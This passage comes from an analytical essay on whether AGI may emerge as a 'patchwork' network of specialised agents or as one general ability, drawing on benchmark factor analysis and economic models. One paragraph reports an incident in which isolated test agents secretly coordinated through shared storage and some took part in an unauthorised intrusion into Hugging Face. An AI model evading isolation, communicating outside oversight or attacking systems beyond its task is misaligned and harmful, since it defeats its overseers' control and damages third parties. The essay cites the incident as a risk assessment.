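In the network version of patchwork AGI, agents do this coordinating work themselves. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary.

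Agent A is an *orchestrator*, which divides up a job and directs the other agents. It *routes* each task to the agent with the most skill or the right tools. If no agent can do a task, the orchestrator can split it up or restate it until the agents can do each piece. This could let a fixed set of specialists take on a new activity without new training.

Agents built by different companies also need common ways to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, a standard for exchanging requests between agents. They think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse, but a better orchestrator could suddenly turn existing agents into a far more capable system. Such a system might even work without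 a central orchestrator, because agents could find one another in directories and buy the skills they lack.

They expect specialists to survive because specialists cost less, and harnesses also encourage specialization. A harness built for one field contains knowledge of that field and makes the model follow its practices, which can make the agent worse at other things. Two agents that use the same model can therefore become different specialists.

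The financial report is a weaker example than it looks, though, because the agents differ mainly in their tools. One capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do all four jobs. Pooling tools lets a team do things its members can't, but engineers could get the same result by giving one member all the tools.

A patchwork AGI would also be hard to recognise, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best groups manage, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters form in which agents exchange a lot of information. A fair comparison would have to give the single agent the same tools and as much computing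 as the group. Otherwise, a group of a thousand agents could appear to have a new ability just because it had made more attempts.

Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people only for narrow specialist tasks or physical work, and if its agents alone set the goals and coordinated the work. Without this kind of limit, the idea would be trivial, because a system could fill any gap by asking a person. But the same paper also describes AGI as a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. That economy wouldn't meet the paper's own conditions, because people would be doing the coordinating.

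The rule also doesn't count the work of the engineers who build the agents. If every new activity required a new hand-built specialist, which then worked without human help, the network would satisfy the rule but still depend on human patching as much as any single model in the training version. To avoid that dependence, the network would have to combine existing skills for new activities or create its own specialists.

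For now the network version is a hypothesis. The Russian technology site iXBT reported, in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, that the Google DeepMind team sees no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and accepts that AGI may arrive as a single model. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents, and compare this with earlier evolutionary transitions such as the appearance of multicellular life. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the idea of a single mind making itself godlike is almost certainly wrong. These researchers also work at Google, and two of them co-wrote both pieces, so their support is less independent than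 it might seem.

### How a team can beat its members

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a mathematical model of firms that employ people, AI agents or both. It shows when a group of uneven workers can do better than an even one. In their small example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers score 1 at coding and 9 at writing. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its average coding skill ȳ₁ and its average writing skill ȳ₂:

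L = 2 / (1/ȳ₁ + 1/ȳ₂)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 2 / (1/5 + 1/5) = 5. Six coders in one firm and six writers in another together produce 59.5 units of output. If the same twelve people form two mixed firms of six, they produce 165.3.

An AI that scored 3 at both skills would have a competence of 3, so it would beat every coder and writer tested alone but lose to a firm that combines coders and writers. Imas and colleagues call the firm's advantage "mosaic intelligence". This example is the clearest argument that a patchwork can be better than its parts.

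The advantage depends on the harmonic mean, which assumes that a firm's weaker skill holds it back. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would score (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, the same as a mixed firm, so mixing would gain nothing. The assumption suits a financial report, where excellent prose can't make up for wrong revenue figures. It less accurately describes work such as a search for new drugs, where one brilliant idea can outweigh many poor ones.

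The advantage also disappears if all the workers are alike. Six copies of a model that scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing still average 9 and 1, and adding more copies doesn't change that. Taking a majority vote among copies can reduce some errors. If a model gets a question wrong one time in ten and its errors are independent, the majority answer of three copies is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But voting can't correct an error that every copy makes, such as misreading the same clock.

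This is a serious problem for the network version, because many current teams consist of one model with different instructions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, observe that specialisation among AI agents is often superficial, and that teams often gain from working in parallel rather than from having different skills. They consider it an open question how much more intelligent than its members a group of similar models can become. Tomašev and colleagues list the use of copies as an advantage, since copies should be less likely to pursue conflicting goals, but copies also have the same gaps.

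If agents specialised more deeply, the benefits might compound. Genewein and colleagues describe a cycle in which the division of labour saves resources, which then support more agents and new specialties. They note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food. Such a cycle would make a whole network's growth self-sustaining, but they think it unclear whether the process will matter much for AI.

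### Coordination as a missing skill

Even a team of true specialists has to coordinate, and Imas and colleagues treat coordination as a separate ability. They add two coordinators to their example, who each score only 1 at both coding and writing. Tested alone, the coordinators are the worst workers in the economy, but putting one in each mixed firm raises total output from 165.3 to 182.0.

Coordination also determines how large a team should be. If c is the average coordination score of a firm's members, the size at which output per member peaks is

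m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

When c is 0.75, the score of the coders and writers, the best size is six members. At 0.9 it would be about 16, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. Above 1, each additional member raises the output of every other member. AI agents might exceed 1 because copies of a model can pass on their complete working notes, whereas people have to summarise. Imas and colleagues say the formula is partly arbitrary, and they do not offer it as a forecast.

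AI teams are still far from that threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, in which teams of language models failed 41% to 87% of their tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work or checked results badly. Another 2025 study, by Kim and colleagues, found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Those experiments used models that are now old, but in September 2026 Noam Brown of OpenAI still attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents can do over long periods. Agents being trained to work together easily settle into working separately.

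In July 2026, however, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in cybersecurity tests discovered that they shared a storage area for software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and built on false beliefs about how the tests were scored. Of these agents, 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned work, but it was also a large joint operation that the testers had not arranged. Agents that coordinate poorly on assigned work can apparently still coordinate on something else, so it is risky to infer from failed office tasks that a network is harmless.

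### Whether specialists would stay separate

Trade between agents may be temporary. Séb Krier, one of Tomašev's co-authors, argued in a post that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, not from lone geniuses. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, a LessWrong essay, replies that people collaborate because of human limits. Nobody can hold all knowledge in one head, live long enough to master every field or copy a trained skill into a colleague. AI systems can copy what they have learned, so the essay's author sees little reason for them to remain separate enough to need trade.

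The essay adds that the best general models already lead at almost every task. Somebody regularly announces a specialised system that beats them at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and within months a new general model overtakes it. If so, a network would have few specialists with complementary strengths to combine.

Merging skills is harder than the essay suggests, though. Copying a model's weights copies the whole model, and there is no simple way to transfer only its knowledge of contract law to another network that has learned different things. A commenter similarly suggests that future agents that keep learning on the job may eventually no longer be compatible enough to share what they have learned. Developers can instead train a single model on the data from both specialists, but that is the pipeline for missing skills again, in which developers use specialised agents to identify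 which skills to add next.

Other commenters argue that even a universal model has to specialise in practice, because each job requires different documents, customers and confidential information. One commenter expects that, without jaggedness, a single model could learn any job quickly but could not hold the knowledge for all jobs at once. The essay's author thinks this job-specific knowledge is small, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years and much of what they learn applies to the whole profession. Confidentiality may still keep agents separate, since a law firm won't let a competitor's agent read its case files. But agents that differ only in which files they may read have the same abilities, so an economy with many of them would not support the claim that general ability first appears in a network.

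Cost is a better reason to expect lasting specialists, though it may matter less as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. Suppose a general agent does a job for $10 and a specialist does it for $1. After two years of fourfold declines, the general agent would cost 63 cents and the specialist 6 cents. The specialist would still be ten times cheaper, but the saving per job would have shrunk from $9 to less than 60 cents. A company that does the job a million times a year would still want the specialist, but one that does it twice a week probably wouldn't bother to maintain a separate agent.

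### Human expertise as an archipelago

A patchwork might count as general intelligence without turning into anything else. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, argues that human expertise is itself a collection of narrow skills. Kilov is arguing against David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that intelligence means doing "more with less". Physicists, for example, use a single idea, the inverse square law, to explain gravity, electric forces and sound. On their view, a vast collection of separate calculators would not be intelligent, however much it could do.

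Kilov replies that most experts would fail this standard. Surgeons who are good at one procedure are not necessarily good at closely related ones. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess experts remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expertise can even make it harder to adapt, as it did for stronger bridge players when researchers changed the rules. Kilov argues that apparent flexibility is usually a large store of familiar cases. If people count as intelligent anyway, an "archipelago of experts", consisting of millions of specialised modules, should count too.

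This is a good reason not to demand of AI a kind of reasoning that people rarely manage. It is a weaker reason to think that people are patchworks in the sense that matters for new activities, because most of the evidence concerns what experts can do immediately in an unfamiliar setting, not how much help they need to learn it. A neurologist who wants to treat heart patients can retrain without anyone building a simulated hospital. Forethought likewise argues that physicists can't easily work as doctors, but that the same learning ability lets people master both physics and medicine.

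In one of Kilov's own examples, people often failed to notice a useful connection but could use it after a small hint. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak in 1980, people were asked how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one experiment, only 3 of 15 found the answer without being told that the story was relevant. When the researchers told participants to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

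Kilov agrees that people can learn to apply abstract ideas in new fields, as they have with the inverse square law, but argues that they usually do so by adding knowledge of each field. That may be right, and a patchwork could grow the same way. It is unclear, though, how much work each addition takes. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell cite experiments in which people needed only minutes of spoken instruction to reorganise their brain activity for a task, while other primates needed long training by trial and error to reach the same result.

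## The case that one general ability is closing the gaps

People who reject the patchwork picture think gaps appear because one general ability produces uneven results across fields. They expect most gaps to close as that ability rises, without anyone working on each one separately. AI could stay jagged even as the gaps close. Suppose a model scores −1 in office administration, 0 in tax law and +1.5 in mathematics, in standard deviations from the human average. If a rise in general ability adds 1 to each score, the scores become 0, 1 and 2.5. The gap in office administration has closed, but the scores are as far apart as before, so the jaggedness index J has not changed.

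### Who holds this view

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why companies build environments to teach models to use Slack if models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic's goal is "not to teach the model every possible skill", and compared reinforcement learning with the early days of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of literary text, and it generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages linked from Reddit, and it could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, it would continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change. It began with maths contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. He says skills already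 carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

If Amodei is right, laboratories buy environments for their variety, so the purchases don't show that models need separate training for every skill. But the varied text that GPT-2 needed was already on the web, and OpenAI only had to collect it. For reinforcement learning, developers have to build varied tasks, at hundreds or thousands of dollars each. Amodei's comparison could therefore be right about how models learn, and people could still have a great deal of work to do.

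Amodei also concedes that models need trillions of words of text, far more than any person sees. He suggests that people get a head start from evolution, while a model starts from random numbers, and that a trained model adapts quickly to the material it is given. His remaining doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that AGI would arrive within a couple of years and would "still" be jagged. But he expected the "floor of tasks", meaning a model's level on the tasks it does worst, to be high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He said that new models in late 2025 raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could do from about 20% to about 80%, and he credited much of that gain to better pretraining.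 A model with stronger pretraining also learns faster in every later stage of training, so one improvement can raise many skills.

Brockman gave an example in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. For two years, engineers had written a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to use, and the AI couldn't use programs that lacked a suitable interface. GPT-6 Astra can use the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does, so one broad skill replaces many separate connectors. Brockman called this "almost this universal connector".

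Other parts of Brockman's account fit the patchwork picture better. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind in practical programming because its models had never seen the messy code that companies use. In mid-2025 a team set out to list such gaps and build training environments for them. He also said that progress had come mainly on measurable tasks.

It is also unclear whether the floor has risen much yet. In May, Coey (2026) wrote in *On Jaggedness* that the ceiling keeps rising while the floor remains well below human level. Coey adds that the floor is a lagging indicator, because by the time a model's worst performance matches people's, its average will be far above theirs. The agents that forgot the school pickup in November are evidence against Brockman's claim, but the robot that couldn't load a washing machine is not, because the claim covers only computer work.

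Some people think the general ability arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who also expects AGI to grow out of societies of agents, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that language is an "AGI-complete" task. To predict text well, a model must learn so much about the world that people can ask an open-ended range of things of it. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn better from it.

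Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues from recent history, such as the progress in mathematics since 2021, when AI could not reliably do arithmetic. The past five years suggest that AI will soon become good at things it now does badly, although many people expect it to improve only at what it already does well. Laboratories have worked very hard on mathematics, so a better example from the same essay is the "LLM whisperers" of 2023, who learned special ways of phrasing requests to get more out of language models. Within a couple of years, models could follow plain requests, and most of that skill was no longer needed for any task.

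### How to extract a general factor

The statistical case starts from the fact that a model that beats its rivals at maths usually beats them at coding too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, lay behind it. *Factor analysis* and its close relative, *principal component analysis*, measure how well one number can summarise a whole table of scores. This table shows invented scores for five models:

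| Model | Maths | Coding | Office work | General score G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | −2.04 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | −1.43 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 80 | 1.43 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 60 | 2.04 |

Subtracting each test's average, here 50, and dividing by its standard deviation, here 20, puts the tests on a common scale. Model A's 20 in maths becomes −1.5. The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 when their scores rise in perfect step and 0 when there is no such relationship. Maths has a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and office work, and coding has a correlation of 0.6 with office work.

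The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. For these scores it is

G = 0.61 × maths + 0.56 × coding + 0.56 × office work

The variance of G across the five models is 2.47. The three rescaled tests each have a variance of 1, so G accounts for 2.47 / 3 = 82% of the total variation. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Here it is the difference between coding and office work, which accounts for another 13%. Models A and E are better at coding than expected from their general scores, and B and D are better at office work.

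If K tests all correlate about equally, with an average correlation of r, the first component's share is roughly

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

A large share is therefore mostly another way of saying that the tests agree about which models are better.

### What real scores show

Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its late 2025 article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index and found that the first component captured about half the variance, with every benchmark counting positively towards it. Separately, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, so a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores in other fields nearly as well as its scores in the same field.

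More recent studies have found larger shares. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, covering 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations (a configuration is a model at one setting of how long it reasons). Only 96 configurations had all 12 scores, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance among them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another large collection of AI scores. The usual figure for human mental tests is 40% to 60%.

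These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Krakauer's five tests covered knowledge, maths, science and code. Epoch AI's data also included video, games and office tasks, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores.

Zhu also tested whether the general factor could predict how models score on work tasks. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other 11. That average explained 77% of the differences between models, and using three factors raised the figure only to 81%. This is the best statistical evidence for a general ability, because the calculation never used the hidden scores. It would be stronger if Zhu had hidden all four work benchmarks at once, because each prediction still used the other three.

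Part of the agreement arises because AI models get better at most things with each release, so any table that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, using a slightly different measure, and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few configurations the true fall could be anything from zero to about 33 points. Most of the general factor remains, so models of the same age also tend to be good or bad at everything together. Zhu points out that the adjustment removes real progress as well, so these lower figures may understate the general factor.

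A strong general factor can coexist with enormous gaps. If every office-work score in the invented table were divided by ten, the best model would get only 8 out of 100, and every model would be hopeless at office work. The correlations, G and the 82% would all stay the same, because rescaling cancels the change. The ADeLe Team, researchers who favour a different way of measuring AI, also point out that factor analysis can't find a skill that all models have or all lack, because it doesn't vary between models. Models can have only one to three abilities and still be jagged, because a factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. The ADeLe Team consider those two claims inconsistent.

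*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But when the researchers gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people, the models did much worse with pictures than with text. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain any. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. People's scores on this test did not differ significantly between pictures and text.

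### What the second factor captures

Epoch AI found a second component that was just large enough to stand out from chance. Models scored higher on it if they did well on office and computer-use tasks and poorly on vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as "Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" and took it as a sign of what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

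The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that recent Claude models were still better at software engineering than their general scores suggest. In maths, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, closer than earlier models. The scores are consistent with either general ability improving their maths or Anthropic working on maths specifically. They also don't show that the two fields improve equally fast, because the method rescales each field's scores to match the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

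In other studies, the second factor is different or absent. In Krakauer's data, the second factor separates difficult reasoning, such as competition maths and graduate-level science, from routine execution, such as school arithmetic and short programs. Zhu found only one factor with the standard test, and the four work benchmarks formed a group only when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors. A fundamental division in how models work should appear whichever models and tests researchers choose, but these second factors seem to depend on that choice.

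Krakauer nevertheless expects abilities to spread out. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

### The common-cause objection

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce almost the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, which developers do because customers want all of them. A rich laboratory would do well on every benchmark in that world because it could afford to patch every area.

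The same equation describes both worlds. Write the score of model j on test i as

sᵢⱼ = aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where aⱼ is whatever helps model j on every test and eᵢⱼ is what is peculiar to one test. In the deep world a is ability, and in the contingent world it is roughly the laboratory's budget. Model E in the invented table might be a brilliant general learner, or it might come from a company with separate teams for maths, coding and office work. Either way the first component would account for 82%.

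Correlations can also arise without a general ability or a common budget. Krakauer cites a theory that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, in which each test draws on many small, separate skills, and scores correlate because tests share some of those skills. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, all equally important, and each test uses 80 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 64, which gives a correlation of 64 / 80 = 0.8. The average correlation in Zhu's data is 0.79. An AI model with separate skills like these would be a patchwork, but it could still handle many new activities, because most would reuse skills it already had.

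Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because if developers could only raise one general ability, Anthropic's emphasis on programming should have made its models exceptional at maths too. Epoch AI calls this evidence weak. It thinks the laboratories' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but adds that this training might still generalise very well. Experiments that train a model on some tasks and test it on others provide more direct evidence than benchmark scores.

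Another weakness is that people mostly build benchmarks for work that is easy to grade. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task, which are harder to grade, and a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance. Without story-writing, the share was 81.4%. So the general factor isn't confined to questions with one right answer. But creative exercises are still short and self-contained, and nobody has a leaderboard for running a university's research grants or calming an angry supplier. A benchmark also has to describe its tasks fully enough for any model to attempt them, which removes the need for the local knowledge that Toner thinks most jobs depend on.

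Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that were not in their training data and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make surprising failures seem more common than they are.

### What this view predicts for an unprepared activity

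A county records office might use software that a local firm wrote for it in the 1990s. No AI lab has copied the program for training, and it has no public guide. If one general ability is closing the gaps, a leading model should be able to learn the work from the handbook and the few corrections that a new clerk gets. The models that lead elsewhere should also lead here, whatever their makers specialise in. Next year's models should do better than this year's, even though nobody who trained them has heard of the office.

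These predictions allow exceptions. In Zhu's test, predicting a model's hidden score from its average on the other benchmarks was typically off by about half a standard deviation, and those benchmarks are more like one another than like work in a records office. One failure would prove little, so stronger evidence would be models failing at many activities they hadn't been trained for, with newer models doing no better until someone trained them for each one.

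A good forecast of which tasks a model can do may also need more than one number, even if it doesn't need thousands of separate patches. The ADeLe Team rate how much each task demands of 18 abilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and compare this with a model's record on each ability. They tested the method on 15 older models, including OpenAI's o1 from 2024. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, both from kinds of task not used to fit the method, it gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If this also works for newer models, developers could predict many gaps, and improving one of the 18 abilities might close a group of them.

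Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects the records office to go badly. In remarks that R&D World set beside Brockman's in April 2026, he said such systems often have problems outside the kinds of things they were trained on. He has made this argument since 1998, and thinks specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, may be a better goal for now than AGI.

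## How to test whether a new activity needs much added human effort

To tell a general learner from a patchwork, evaluators need to compare the hours people spend preparing the AI system for each new activity with the hours they would need to prepare a newcomer. No established test makes this comparison. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, finds no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. But researchers have worked out most of the ideas needed for a test of added effort.

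### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, and argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of it. The definition accounts for the system's *priors* (what it knew at the start), its *experience* (the practice it got) and the *generalisation difficulty* (how far the task differs from what it knew and practised). If two chess players are equally strong, but one reached that level in 500 games and the other needed 5 million, the first learns more efficiently.

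ARC Prize, which runs tests based on this definition, warns that developers with unlimited training data can train a system to any level of skill they like, which hides how well it generalises. ARC Prize uses "AGI" only for a system that learns as efficiently as people do and adapts to problems its developers did not anticipate.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether intelligence is only efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. One of the speakers also asks what "efficiency" means. A tester could count examples, attempts, computing or human hours, and a system might do well on one count and badly on another. Chollet's definition concerns the learner's own experience, but the dispute over patchwork AI is mainly about human hours, so those have to be the main measure, with the system's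 experience recorded beside them.

Measuring how quickly an AI learns has a considerable practical advantage over testing what it can already do, because no fixed list of activities stays complete. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) separates AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. Testers would have to try the first kind on an ever-growing list of tasks, while the second has an obvious metric, the speed at which it adapts to new tasks.

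*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring human work. It proposes counting the settings that people have to choose for a system on each task, so that a system that needs fifty is less adaptive than one that needs five. The book is right that benchmark scores conceal a continuous stream of human specification. But a person can choose one setting in a minute and spend a week on another, and much of the work of patching involves no settings. The count would omit designers who write a rubric for good slides, for example, whereas counting hours is cruder but includes everyone's work.

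### The ladder of generality

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe the history of computing as a *ladder of generality*. Each rung is a method that reduces the effort people need to get a computer to do a new task. Engineers once built machines that each did a single kind of calculation. With programmable computers, they only had to write a new program. Machine learning let them collect examples instead of working out rules, and now people can often just ask a pretrained model to do the task. Narayanan and Kapoor give the ladder a section in their book *AI Snake Oil* and return to it in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology".

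On this account, generality is a matter of degree, measured by the effort each new task requires. The account leaves open whether that effort will keep falling until it is no more than it takes to train a person. Narayanan and Kapoor expect generality to increase slowly. A review of their essay in Jotwell, a journal where law professors recommend new work, attributes the slow pace to the difficulty of getting people and institutions to develop and adopt new applications. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* considers the possible reply that skills learned on tasks suited to a laboratory might carry over to areas with little feedback.

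The measured effort per task depends on when the counting stops. In slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and points out that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. Counting only until the model scores well would leave out the work of turning it into something a workplace such as the county records office could use.

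### What Cotra and Narayanan would accept as evidence

In April 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They tried to find observations that would favor one of their views over the other. Like Reed, Narayanan thinks AI systems will often have to learn from real work. He concludes that the outside world limits the speed of AI development, because developers must wait for data from that work and people may not want to be test subjects while the system makes mistakes.

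Cotra thought AI companies might get round this limit through transfer from games, code and simulations. For illustration, an AI that had done 10 million practice runs on video games might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. If each example took a person an hour to produce, 10,000 would take less than twice the roughly 6,000 hours in three years of full-time legal study, while 10 million would take more than 1,600 times those hours.

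Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind would count against his view. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop, purely or mostly in a laboratory, any real-world capability such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could plan a wedding reliably, even if it was far too slow and expensive to sell, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He said a general personal assistant that worked out of the box by 2026 would be a "big shift". The agents that failed four in ten everyday tasks in November 2026 fall some way short of that.

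Narayanan's speed limit and the patchwork picture are different claims, so evidence against one can leave the other intact. Suppose a company simulated the wedding business so well that its agent could start work without ever having met a real couple. That would refute the speed limit for weddings. But it would still fit the patchwork picture, because the simulation would be a very expensive patch and the company might have to build another for funerals.

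Cotra looked for a reproducible measurement of how quickly models learn from few examples but did not find a good one. It is hard to confirm that a model is learning something it did not already know. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language absent from its training data. Cotra knew of such a study but found it unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent. A useful test therefore needs both unfamiliar material and a standard that matters to somebody, but the general assistant and the wedding planner supply only the standard.

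### The ratio of added effort to a newcomer's training

Number the new activities in the order in which testers name them. Let h(k) be the added human effort for the kth activity, meaning all the hours people work after testers have named it to get the system to a fixed standard. Let b(k) be the newcomer baseline, the hours people work to bring a competent person who is new to the activity to the same standard. Their ratio is

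r(k) = h(k) / b(k)

If the records office model takes 60 hours of human work and a new clerk takes 30, r is 2.

If the training version of the patchwork picture is right, r should stay well above 1 from one activity to the next. If one general ability is closing the gaps, r should fall towards 1 or below as models improve.

Using the ratio r accounts for changes in the difficulty of the activities. Suppose the added effort falls from 40 hours to 4, but the newcomer's training also falls from 10 hours to 1. The added effort fell because the later activities were easier, and r stays at 4.

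Suppose a newcomer needs 10 hours of training for each of 100 activities. In one case the system needs 40 hours of added effort for each activity, and in the other it needs 40 / √k hours for the kth activity.

| Activity | Flat effort (hours) | r | Falling effort (hours) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| 4th | 40 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| 16th | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 100th | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

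Preparing the system for all 100 activities takes 4,000 hours if the effort per activity stays flat and about 744 if it falls, compared with 1,000 for newcomers. With falling effort, the system takes less time to prepare than a newcomer from the 17th activity on, but its running total doesn't drop below the newcomers' total until the 53rd. After two activities, the totals are 80 hours with flat effort and 68 with falling effort, a difference that one unusually awkward activity could hide. A test with only a handful of activities would not distinguish the two cases.

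A falling curve isn't enough to refute the training version, because patches that help one another would also produce one. The curve's level matters too. In the earlier example of 8,000 combinations, the last activity still took 55 hours, compared with a newcomer's 10, so r would be 5.5.

#### What to count

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides the human effort of working with an AI agent into specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and breaking the job into pieces the agent can handle. All of this belongs in h(k), as does the work of building environments, graders and any new parts of the harness. The same kinds of help belong in b(k) when a new clerk receives them.

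It is less clear whether to count the clerk's own hours. Suppose training takes 30 hours, of which 24 are the clerk's and 6 a colleague's, and the AI system takes 12 hours of human work. If we count everyone's hours, r is 12 / 30 = 0.4. If we count only the help each learner gets from other people, r is 12 / 6 = 2. An employer comparing costs would prefer the first figure, because the clerk has to be paid while learning. The second better measures whether the system learns from as little help as a person does. The baseline b(k) here includes all the hours, but testers should publish both figures, because a system may do well only on the first.

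Testers also have to fix how much work each learner does during the trial. Liang models a job as E small decisions. For a share ν of them the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. If checking, correcting and dividing up the work take an average of c_v, c_c and c_d units of effort per decision, the total is

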